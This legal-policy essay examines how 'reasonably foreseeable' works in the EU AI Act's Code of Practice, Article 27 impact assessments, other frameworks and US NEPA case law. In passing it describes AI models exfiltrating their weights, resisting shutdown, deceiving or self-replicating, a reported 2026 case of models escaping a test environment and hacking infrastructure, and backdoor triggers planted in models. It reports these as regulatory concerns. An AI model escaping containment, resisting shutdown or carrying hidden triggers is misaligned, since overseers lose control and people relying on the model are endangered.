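A phrase as broad as "loss of control" is difficult to test. The Code therefore requires signatories to write an appropriate number of scenarios in which each risk might materialise, in appropriate detail, and then to model the pathways that lead there. In one scenario, a model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside server and keep running there. Evaluators can test separately whether the model can find the weights, get past the network controls and pay for the server. The parties in *Wagon Mound No. 1* argued about how specifically to describe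 the harm after the wharf had burned, whereas a signatory must write down a specific chain of events beforehand. If something similar later happens, the document will weaken any defence that the harm was unforeseeable.

The person whose foresight counts here is also better informed than the ordinary developer. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and a higher standard than best practice. They must also run open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour, which Article 9 does not expressly require. They must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and in most cases let independent outsiders test it.

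The next step is to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. Samwald and colleagues accept a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. Not requiring a number is sensible for an event that has never happened, since a figure like 0.3% would imply knowledge that nobody has. But it also leaves room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, because it is hard to prove that "moderate" was wrong. Like the Act, the Code sets no minimum probability.

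The decision to release a model depends mainly on its capabilities. For each specified systemic risk, the signatory must define tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure that normally takes years of training. Evaluators can test for this ability, but they cannot test how many terrorists would attempt the procedure.

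The signatory then adds a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. Uncertainty therefore counts in favour of caution, whereas in a negligence claim it usually helps the defendant, because the injured person has to prove what was foreseeable. A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but the Code does not fix an acceptable level. Each firm chooses its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office.

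The Code mostly uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" about the future of a firm's models. Signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They must also report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. A firm can do less work on a model that resembles one already found safe, but only if, among other conditions, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario. Unlike the court in *Roe*, which judged an old accident, a signatory has to make predictions about a model it has not yet built.

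### Precaution and the Pfizer judgment

In one of the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which they consider particularly important for systemic risks where data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. They conclude that signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research directions when identifying risks.

Under EU case law, this does not justify regulating against every fear. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) decided in September 2002. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working.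 Scientists disagreed about how far this happened, and the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban and lost.

The court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture. But the authorities do not need conclusive proof; the risk need only be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". They must obtain a scientific assessment before acting, but may depart from their advisers' conclusions if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

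A risk therefore needs some evidence behind it, even if the evidence is thin. The risk can be unprecedented, or disputed by competent scientists, but it can't rest on reasoning alone, even good reasoning. Without evidence about how actual models behave, the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would seize power is conjecture in the court's sense. Experiments in which models resisted being switched off provide some data, although the conditions were artificial. Extrapolation may or may not qualify. If each new model scores higher than the last on a virology test, it is reasonable to plan for the next one to score higher still, but much less reasonable to predict from the same trend a machine that can do anything.

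On the separate question of improbability, the court accepted that zero risk does not exist and left it to the authorities to decide how much risk society should tolerate.

*Pfizer* limits what public authorities may impose, and the case concerned a ban imposed by the Council. The Code requires much less, and only of firms that have agreed to it. It mainly requires them to assess the risk. The court expected the authorities to do the same before banning anything, so requiring strong evidence before that assessment would be circular. The judgment would matter more if the Commission ordered a firm to restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to mitigate a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". That wording seems to build a limit much like *Pfizer*'s into the Act.

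### The dispute over the list

The four specified risks came out of an eight-month argument. In the first draft, from November 2024, the chairs named six kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Carey notes that the second and third drafts gave more detail on the factors that help determine whether a risk is systemic, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it.

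By the third draft, in March 2025, the Code had two lists of risks. Every signatory had to assess the four risks on the main list, which are also in the final Code. Risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, were on a second list of "other types of risk for potential consideration".

Critics attacked this draft from opposite sides. In March 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable AI models, objected to including loss of control, which it called closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. The objection was mainly that the risk is unexplained, the kind of objection that carries most weight in negligence law. Technology companies in general wanted a narrower list.

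The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and other civil society organisations had the opposite complaint. They objected that the draft made risks to fundamental rights optional, since signatories would have to consider them only where they were reasonably foreseeable. This condition is strange for discrimination, which nobody needs foresight to identify because algorithms have already treated people unfairly based on their nationality or sex.

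Samwald and colleagues explain their choice of the four risks only briefly in the final text. They based it on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk set out elsewhere in the Code, and took account of international approaches, as Recital 110 suggests. One essential characteristic on their list is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which probably explains most of the choice. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, which did not require an advanced AI model. It is more plausible that only the best models can give advice that helps a novice make a pathogen.

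That argument does not refute the critics' case, because Recital 110 also mentions bias, discrimination and privacy, and it draws on the same international approaches. Weaker models may also be capable of manipulation. The chairs had some freedom to decide which harms to include, and they chose the most dramatic ones.

Both sides got something in the final Code. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list, but the Code defines it modestly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also names ways this might happen, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed, each of which testers can look for. Fundamental rights moved up from "potential consideration" to one of the five types of risk that signatories must use when they compile their lists, with non-discrimination and privacy as examples. But a signatory can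 still decide that a particular risk of discrimination is not systemic, whereas it must treat loss of control as systemic.

The chairs exempted the catastrophic risks from the case-by-case test but left harms that were already happening subject to it. The foreseeability threshold therefore applied to present harms and not to catastrophes, which is the reverse of what someone would predict if they expected "reasonably foreseeable" to protect firms from speculation. The European Commission has since described the duties a little more broadly. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights beside the four specified risks as examples of large-scale harm that providers must address.

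### Do the firms decide what counts?

Carey, writing while the Code was still in draft, argues that the Act lets the firms that create systemic risk define what it covers. The threshold of 10^25 operations triggers a developer's duties but doesn't specify which harms to look for. Developers help draft the Code and technical standards that have to fill this gap, then carry out the assessments themselves. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can quantify and model by technical means, and sees the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft as a sign of this.

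The criticism is fair about the open process, in which the firm compiles the list and then shortens it, but it fits the specified risks less well. Although Hugging Face and others lobbied, independent chairs wrote the list of specified risks, and signatories cannot remove anything from it. A preference for quantifiable risks does not explain its contents either. The compulsory list includes loss of control, which may be the hardest candidate to quantify, and omits discrimination, which is comparatively easy to measure, for example by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

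The firms have more power at a later stage. A signatory must assess loss of control, but it can rate the risk "unlikely", set its tiers high and release the model. The Code obliges it to justify each of these choices, but the AI Office needs staff who understand the justification well enough to challenge it. Carey's objection is therefore as much about the regulator's capacity as about the law. It is strongest for a firm like Meta, which is bound by Article 55 but has not signed the Code and so has not accepted even the compulsory list.

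Carey also doubts that law can keep up with the science, and cites EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets. The rules let small fish escape because scientists thought this would preserve stocks, but experts later questioned whether it was wise to keep catching the largest fish. A fixed list of four AI risks could become outdated in the same way. The Code's safeguard is its open process, which could identify risks that nobody had in mind in 2025, provided that firms use it seriously.

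Carey identifies another gap, between models and the products that other firms build on them. The developer of a powerful model has to manage systemic risk, but a company that builds the model into a product has few duties beyond transparency unless the product is high-risk. The Code narrows the gap from the developer's side, since signatories recognise that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may integrate the model. This places no duty on the integrating company, which may know far more than the developer about how people use its product.

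### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. As a last resort, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual turnover. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks.

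In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which had likened loss of control to science fiction 16 months earlier. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office as well as to the public. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

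By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents involving their models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Formal action began on 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In an interview reported by Euractiv, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how firms prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). These questions concern safeguards, and Virkkunen did not describe any about whether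 the risks were foreseeable.

Later requests focused on loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or formally found a breach of these rules by early December.

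Virkkunen maintains that the Act is adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, The News International reported on 9 October in *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

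Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, so the Act may not cover a model that breaks out during an internal test before release. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise along its entire lifecycle. One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply Article 55 to the development of any model that the provider eventually releases. A model that a provider builds only for its own use might then fall outside Article 55, however dangerous it is. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

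If OpenAI or Anthropic contested a fine over such an incident, its best argument would probably be that the Act did not apply to the model at that stage. The company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape, because both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess the risk of loss of control and to guard against models copying themselves out of secure storage.

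## Impact assessments for AI systems

An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out, usually before it starts using a system, whom the system might harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The idea comes from environmental law, under which US agencies have had to assess their major projects since 1970. Articles 9 and 55 of the AI Act place duties on the firms that build AI, whereas the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a benefits agency, is responsible for most impact assessments. Often a project manager fills in the form with some help from a lawyer, and may never have tested an AI model.

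An impact assessment mainly makes the organisation write down the harms it has considered, sometimes for a regulator or the public to read, and seldom stops a project on its own. It therefore matters a great deal which harms belong in the assessment. Of five prominent instruments, three use "likely" and two use "reasonably foreseeable".

### The instruments that use "likely"

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists these deployers as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Each must identify the groups its use is likely to affect and the "specific risks of harm likely to have an impact" on them. It must also describe how often and for how long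 it will use the system, how people will oversee it, and what it will do if the risks materialise. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so the operator of a grid-balancing system does not have to do this assessment, even though a blackout can kill people.

How many rights a deployer must consider is unsettled. Technology's Legal Edge (2024), commenting on a provisional text of the Act, left open whether an organisation could consider only the rights most likely to be affected. Limiting the assessment in this way would add a second test of likelihood to the one in the text.

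The Digital Omnibus also postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, but it did not change the test for harms. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* lets deployers copy the relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their impact assessment.

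The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for Article 27 of the AI Act on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and send the result to their market surveillance authority. Many will probably assume that completing it is all Article 27 requires, so the wording of its questions on harm may matter more in practice than the wording of the Act.

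Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment when the processing of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The word "likely" determines whether an organisation needs an assessment, but the organisation is not expected to calculate a probability. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list nine warning signs, such as automated decisions with legal effects, large-scale processing and vulnerable people, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. The assessment must cover the risks to the people whose data the organisation processes, and Article 35 does not limit these to likely ones. It can therefore include a rare harm if that harm comes from the handling of personal data. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the AI Act's assessment covers everyone the system affects, whether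 or not through their data, but expects the two assessments to overlap largely in practice.

Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the project in one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines each level by the impacts a decision "will likely" have. At Level IV, these impacts are very high and often irreversible. As the directive stood in April 2024, a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

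In an early draft of its guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, the Government of Canada described Level IV as including systems whose compromise "could reasonably be expected to cause serious to catastrophic harm". This is close to a foreseeability test. It would have covered a system that does little damage in normal use but could do a great deal if hijacked. The level definitions in the directive contain nothing similar.

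### The instruments that use "reasonably foreseeable"

*AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005), issued in May 2025 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is guidance, so an organisation follows it only by choice or because a customer insists. It covers effects on individuals, groups and society. Its clause on harms is headed "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". A marked-up draft from January 2025 also contains the heading "Actual and potential impacts", so the drafters seem to have replaced "potential", which could cover almost anything, with the narrower "reasonably foreseeable".

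The ISO/IEC draft standard treats failures separately from ordinary harms and benefits. Its example form has separate entries for the impact of reasonably foreseeable misuse and the impact of a system failure, so an assessor who uses it has to consider what happens when the system stops working. But the introduction's examples of foreseeable harm are familiar ones, such as discrimination, environmental damage and job losses.

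Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required organisations that use AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination, and to analyse those risks in a yearly impact assessment. Government Technology reported in 2025 that the state had delayed enforcement from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect, and that the new law omits both the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The new law consists mostly of transparency duties and consumer rights for automated decisions. These begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

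### What a test of likelihood leaves out

A test of likelihood screens harms by their probability. Foreseeability, at least as the High Court of Australia defined it in *Wyong*, does not.

Suppose an agency estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a software fault will stop payments to a million people for a month. The agency can describe how this would happen, so it is foreseeable. But the chance of it happening over ten years of use is only about 1%, so an assessor who takes the word "likely" literally will leave the fault out, no matter how many people would be unable to pay their rent.

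The result also depends on whether the assessor considers each claim or the whole system. If a system wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, any particular claimant is unlikely to be wrongly refused. But if the agency handles 500,000 claims a year, it should expect about 500 wrongful refusals, and at least one is practically certain. Common harms to individuals therefore pass the test easily when the assessor considers the whole system. This doesn't make a single event that affects everybody at once any more likely to pass, because there is only one system to fail.

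Article 27 can also be read more generously. The phrase "risks of harm likely to have an impact" on certain groups could mean that the harm will probably happen, or that the harm, if it happened, would probably fall on those groups. The second reading fits better with the Act's definition of risk, which has no minimum probability. It also fits better with Article 27's requirement that deployers take into account the provider's instructions under Article 13, which must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. It would be odd to make a provider tell the deployer about a foreseeable danger and then let the deployer leave it out of the assessment as unlikely.

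Judges elsewhere have read "likely" broadly when the harm is grave. In *Re H* (1996), a case about when a court may take a child into care, the House of Lords held that a child is "likely" to suffer harm if the harm is a real possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored, given how serious it would be. English decisions do not bind EU courts, and no court has yet interpreted Article 27. Until one does, deployers will probably choose the reading that involves less work.

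### A benefits agency and three failures

In 2028, a public agency might adopt a general-purpose model to decide claims for disability benefit. The model reads each claimant's medical letters and grants or refuses the claim. Three things could go wrong:

- The model misreads a letter and refuses somebody who is entitled to the money.
- The developer's servers go down for two weeks. The agency has let most of its caseworkers go, so nobody can process the claims by hand.
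- Attackers have planted a hidden flaw in the model during training. One day it makes the model act destructively in every organisation that uses it, including hospitals and banks as well as the agency, and thousands of people die.

The table shows how each instrument would probably apply, supposing that the agency were subject to all of them.

| Instrument | Wrongful refusal | Two-week outage | Catastrophic failure of the model |
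|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Included | Included only if "likely" | Excluded on the literal reading; harm to claimants included on the generous one |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Included | Included as a loss of access to personal data | Included only for harm through claimants' data |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Included | Included as a system failure | Included if reasonably foreseeable |
| Canada's assessment | Included through the score | Not scored as such, but some levels require a continuity plan | No risk area covers it |
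| Colorado's 2024 Act | Included only if discriminatory | Included only if discriminatory | Excluded |

These instruments handle the wrongful refusal better than the other harms. Only Colorado's Act would have missed some cases, because it was limited to discrimination. It would have covered a model that refused people with mental illnesses more often than others with equally strong claims, but not one that made random mistakes. The Act was also written for those "doing business" in the state, so it might have applied to a contractor running the scheme but not to the agency itself.

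The outage example shows how strict "likely" can be. If the chance of a two-week outage is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. A sensible manager would plan for an outage at those odds, but it is still less likely than not. On the literal reading, the agency could therefore leave it out of an Article 27 assessment. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the agency would have to consider it as a system failure.

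Limits on subject matter exclude the catastrophe as much as the probability test does. Colorado's foreseeability test set a low bar for probability, but the Act did not cover mass death from any cause other than discrimination. The GDPR covers a rare event only to the extent that it harms people through their data, for example if the model deletes claimants' records. Article 27 covers people the system affects "in the specific context" of the agency's use, so even on the generous reading it does not cover deaths in hospitals that use the same model.

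Of the impact assessment frameworks, ISO/IEC 42005 is the most likely to cover the whole of a disaster in which a hidden trigger makes a model fail across many organisations. Researchers have planted such triggers in experiments, so specialists can explain the mechanism in outline. A project manager in a benefits agency may not know about those experiments, but a reasonable agency would at least ask its supplier what could make the model fail. Whether such a widespread disaster is foreseeable to any one of those organisations is still open to argument, and the standard has no court or regulator to settle the question.

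An agency in the EU may also face a foreseeability test if it uses a general-purpose assistant that was not meant for high-risk uses to decide benefit claims. Article 25 of the AI Act may then make the agency the system's provider, which would add the duties of Article 9, including that test, to those it already has as a deployer.

### How Canada's scoring treats severe harms

Departments use the Canadian questionnaire, and the Government of Canada gives eligibility for benefits as an example of a decision it covers. The risk questions carry a maximum of 169 points. Only 52 of these are for the section on impact, which includes people's rights, health and economic interests, compared with 55 for the section on data.

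A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Severity alone therefore cannot bring a project to the top two levels, though a real project would also score points in other sections. Very good mitigation measures by the department also reduce the score by 15%.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so uncertainty also lowers the score. For a risk that nobody has investigated, this is the opposite of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to add a safety margin because their tests may have missed something.

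Under the directive as it stood in April 2024, a person had to make the final decision in Level III and IV systems, so the benefits agency's model could not have refused a claim by itself. At the higher levels, the department also had to plan for the system being unavailable. A low score would have removed the precautions that matter most in an outage.

An alternative is to rate probability and severity separately and never add them up. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) recommends a similar approach to researchers with EU funding. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. An assessor could record that a failure was very unlikely but would be devastating to the right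 to life, and a good result on privacy would not cancel this out. The advice is not official EU guidance, and it helps only with harms that somebody has already thought of.

Both EU and Canadian assessments can go out of date. Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer has to update its answers only if it "considers" that something has changed. A developer may replace the underlying model several times a year without the deployer noticing. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and then review it on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains that the risks are hard to anticipate fully during development.

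### What completed assessments record

No published study appears to count how often completed AI impact assessments mention rare or severe harms. No assessments under Article 27 are due yet, and Colorado's will never exist. The available evidence is about how organisations approach assessment, or about the forms themselves.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers and deployers of AI systems, and AI experts, in several countries including Germany and Ireland. It found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low. FRA explains that the study relied on what people told interviewers, so it does not show what they would write on an assessment form. Still, organisations that struggle to assess discrimination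 are unlikely to be recording remote failures of the underlying model.

Canada is the best place to look for completed assessments because its departments have to publish them. World Privacy Forum (2024) reviewed the Canadian process and noted that its users include the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It also found that officials had revised the questions and scoring. These findings do not show whether the departments considered catastrophic risks.

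The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a published example close to the benefits case, describes a machine learning model that picks out the employment insurance claims officers should recalculate first. The department expected the model to reduce a backlog and let officers concentrate on cases with a significant effect on claimants or the programme. When asked how it would confine the system to those needs, the department began by stressing strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines. That statement addresses compliance more than what the model might do, though one form is little evidence of how other assessments are answered.

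*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or specific to one field, and have not been thoroughly validated across different organisations. For rare harms, a simple and useful first study would be to count how many of the published Canadian assessments describe a failure of the whole system, or any harm that the department thinks improbable.

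### Harms that the assessor cannot observe

There is a good case for letting a benefits agency assess only the harms it can observe. It normally has no access to the model's weights and cannot test whether somebody has planted a flaw in them. It would have to rely on the news for anything it wrote about such a flaw, and its estimate of the probability would be worthless. Writing about it would also leave less time for other harms. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suffered from false accusations and bias on a large scale, and an official with two days for an assessment should probably spend them on errors of that kind. The developer can run the tests that the agency can't, and may have to do so under Article 55.

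However, the developer may not record the rest, because Article 55 covers only the most capable models. The company that turns the model into a benefits product has to consider foreseeable risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce. Neither firm is likely to know that the agency has let its caseworkers go, or how many claimants would run out of money within a fortnight. If the agency leaves out a failure because it is improbable, or because it would start inside somebody else's model, there may be no document that describes how that failure would affect claimants.

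The case for limiting an assessment to observable harms is strongest for the cause and probability of a failure. It is much weaker for the consequences, which the agency can observe better than anyone. Without taking a view on hidden flaws, the agency could write that it depends on one model from one developer, that a sudden failure would stop payments to 400,000 people, and that returning to manual processing would take three months. If it wants a view on hidden flaws, it can seek help. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* suggests, but does not require, that deployers involve independent experts and representatives of the affected groups.

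These entries would be even more useful to the market surveillance authority that receives them, because it could count how many public services depend on the same model. No single agency can see that number, which largely determines how bad a failure of the model would be. An agency is probably free to record more than Article 27 requires. Gill-Pedro argues that a public authority's decision to carry out a broader or deeper assessment falls outside the scope of EU law, so a provider that loses business as a result could not challenge the decision under the EU's internal market rules.

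## Environmental impact assessment in the United States: low-probability catastrophes since 1978

US federal agencies and their critics have argued for decades about which catastrophes belong in an environmental impact assessment, so courts have ruled repeatedly on how these assessments should treat rare disasters. No court has yet decided the question for AI impact assessments.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, applies to major projects that a federal agency builds, funds or approves, such as a dam or a nuclear plant. If a project may significantly affect the environment, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, publish a draft and respond to public comments. If the agency is unsure, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. When that ends in a "finding of no significant impact", the agency does not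 have to write the full statement. Opponents can challenge either the assessment or the full statement in court.

### The worst-case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that NEPA created, issued regulations that bound all federal agencies. One of them, which the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) reprinted when repealing it, covered gaps in knowledge. An agency first had to disclose the gap. If the information was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. Otherwise it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

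The rule set no minimum probability. *Sierra Club v Sigler* (1983) concerned a plan for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. The Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo there.

Agencies resented the time and expense the rule required. They also had no obvious place to stop, since they could keep adding conditions that made an accident worse. For example, a supertanker losing all its oil would do more harm in a hurricane during the spawning season. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) worried that the rule had led courts to demand more than was reasonable. In 1983 it had already proposed that agencies apply the rule only above some initial level of probability. Critics replied that this would weaken the analysis of low-probability events with severe consequences, the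 very events the rule was meant to cover, and the Council withdrew the proposal in 1984.

Two years later the Council repealed the worst-case requirement, saying it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Some commenters suspected that agencies did not want to admit the harm their favoured projects might do. The Council argued that a worst-case analysis was a poor way to deal with missing information, but did not claim that one was impossible to write.

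### What replaced it

The 1986 rule still required agencies to disclose missing information and to obtain it if the cost was reasonable. An agency that could not obtain the information had to explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely impacts using methods "generally accepted in the scientific community". For this purpose, the Council defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include impacts with catastrophic consequences, even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, "not based on pure conjecture", and "within the rule of reason".

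The Council gave "credible" in the first condition its dictionary meaning, "capable of being believed". An agency could not present only the views of scientists who agreed with it. It had to include "responsible opposing views", though it could then decide which view to accept. The Council declined to prescribe a method such as formal risk assessment, but expected that the work would often include literature searches and peer review.

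The rule of reason came from the courts. In 1973 the appeals court in Washington, DC, considered the government's programme to develop a new type of nuclear reactor that was still years from commercial use. It held that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but could not avoid writing an environmental impact statement just because doing so involved some forecasting.

The Council did not define "pure conjecture", but the phrase seems to exclude much the same claims as the EU court's later bar on "purely hypothetical" risks, those for which nobody can offer evidence. Of the four things people mean by calling a risk speculative, only the lack of any explanation is likely to exclude it, because the definition expressly allows for improbable catastrophes, does not exclude unprecedented ones, and requires credible evidence but not a large amount of it.

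But the rule had two weaknesses. An agency could not know whether its analysis of a catastrophe would have credible support until it had done some of that analysis, so an agency that preferred not to look could dismiss the risk as conjecture at the outset. The rule also applied only to full impact statements, so an agency that found no significant impact in a shorter assessment never had to comply with it.

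### A ski resort and a herd of deer

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the repeal of the 1978 worst-case rule. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on a mountain in Washington State, and opponents feared it would harm the local mule deer. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the Forest Service had to write a worst-case analysis if it could not make a reasoned estimate of the effect on the herd. The court of appeals thought the repeal made no difference because the rule had only restated what earlier court decisions required.

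The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but not by this particular method, and that courts should defer to the Council because it had good reasons for changing the method. The justices accepted that agencies still had a duty to describe remote but potentially severe impacts, but agencies only had to base the description on scientific opinion, not on the worst outcome anyone could imagine.

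*Robertson* also shows that such a description need not change an agency's decision. The Court said the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

In a companion case, *Marsh v Oregon Natural Resources Council*, the Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if significant new information appears while part of the project remains to be done. A danger can therefore become foreseeable partway through a project, though courts should largely defer to the agency on whether the new information is significant.

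### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, the utility PG&E applied to store spent nuclear fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could quantify the risk, that NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and that it could not discuss security in a public process.

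In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's arguments for not considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The court asked whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. In 1988 it had used the same test to excuse the Air Force from discussing nuclear war when it built an emergency communications network, although opponents argued that the network would make war more likely and would be a target.

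The court found it hard to reconcile the NRC's position that, as a matter of law, a terrorist attack was too speculative to consider with the agency's own security work. The NRC was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security at nuclear sites, and since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a hypothetical attack by a specified number of attackers using specified weapons and tactics. The court also held that an agency can study how attackers might strike, and what they might release, without calculating how likely they are to try.

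The judges thought the NRC had misunderstood worst-case analysis by confusing an improbable event with an extreme outcome. They cited guidance from 1981 about a plant whose cooling system might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The worst case was the loss of the whole fishery, but the analysis also had to cover milder, more likely outcomes. The Mothers for Peace wanted the NRC to assume an attack and examine the range of likely consequences, which the judges considered neither a worst-case analysis nor "pure conjecture". The NRC still had a duty to assess the environmental impact, though the need for secrecy might change the procedure.

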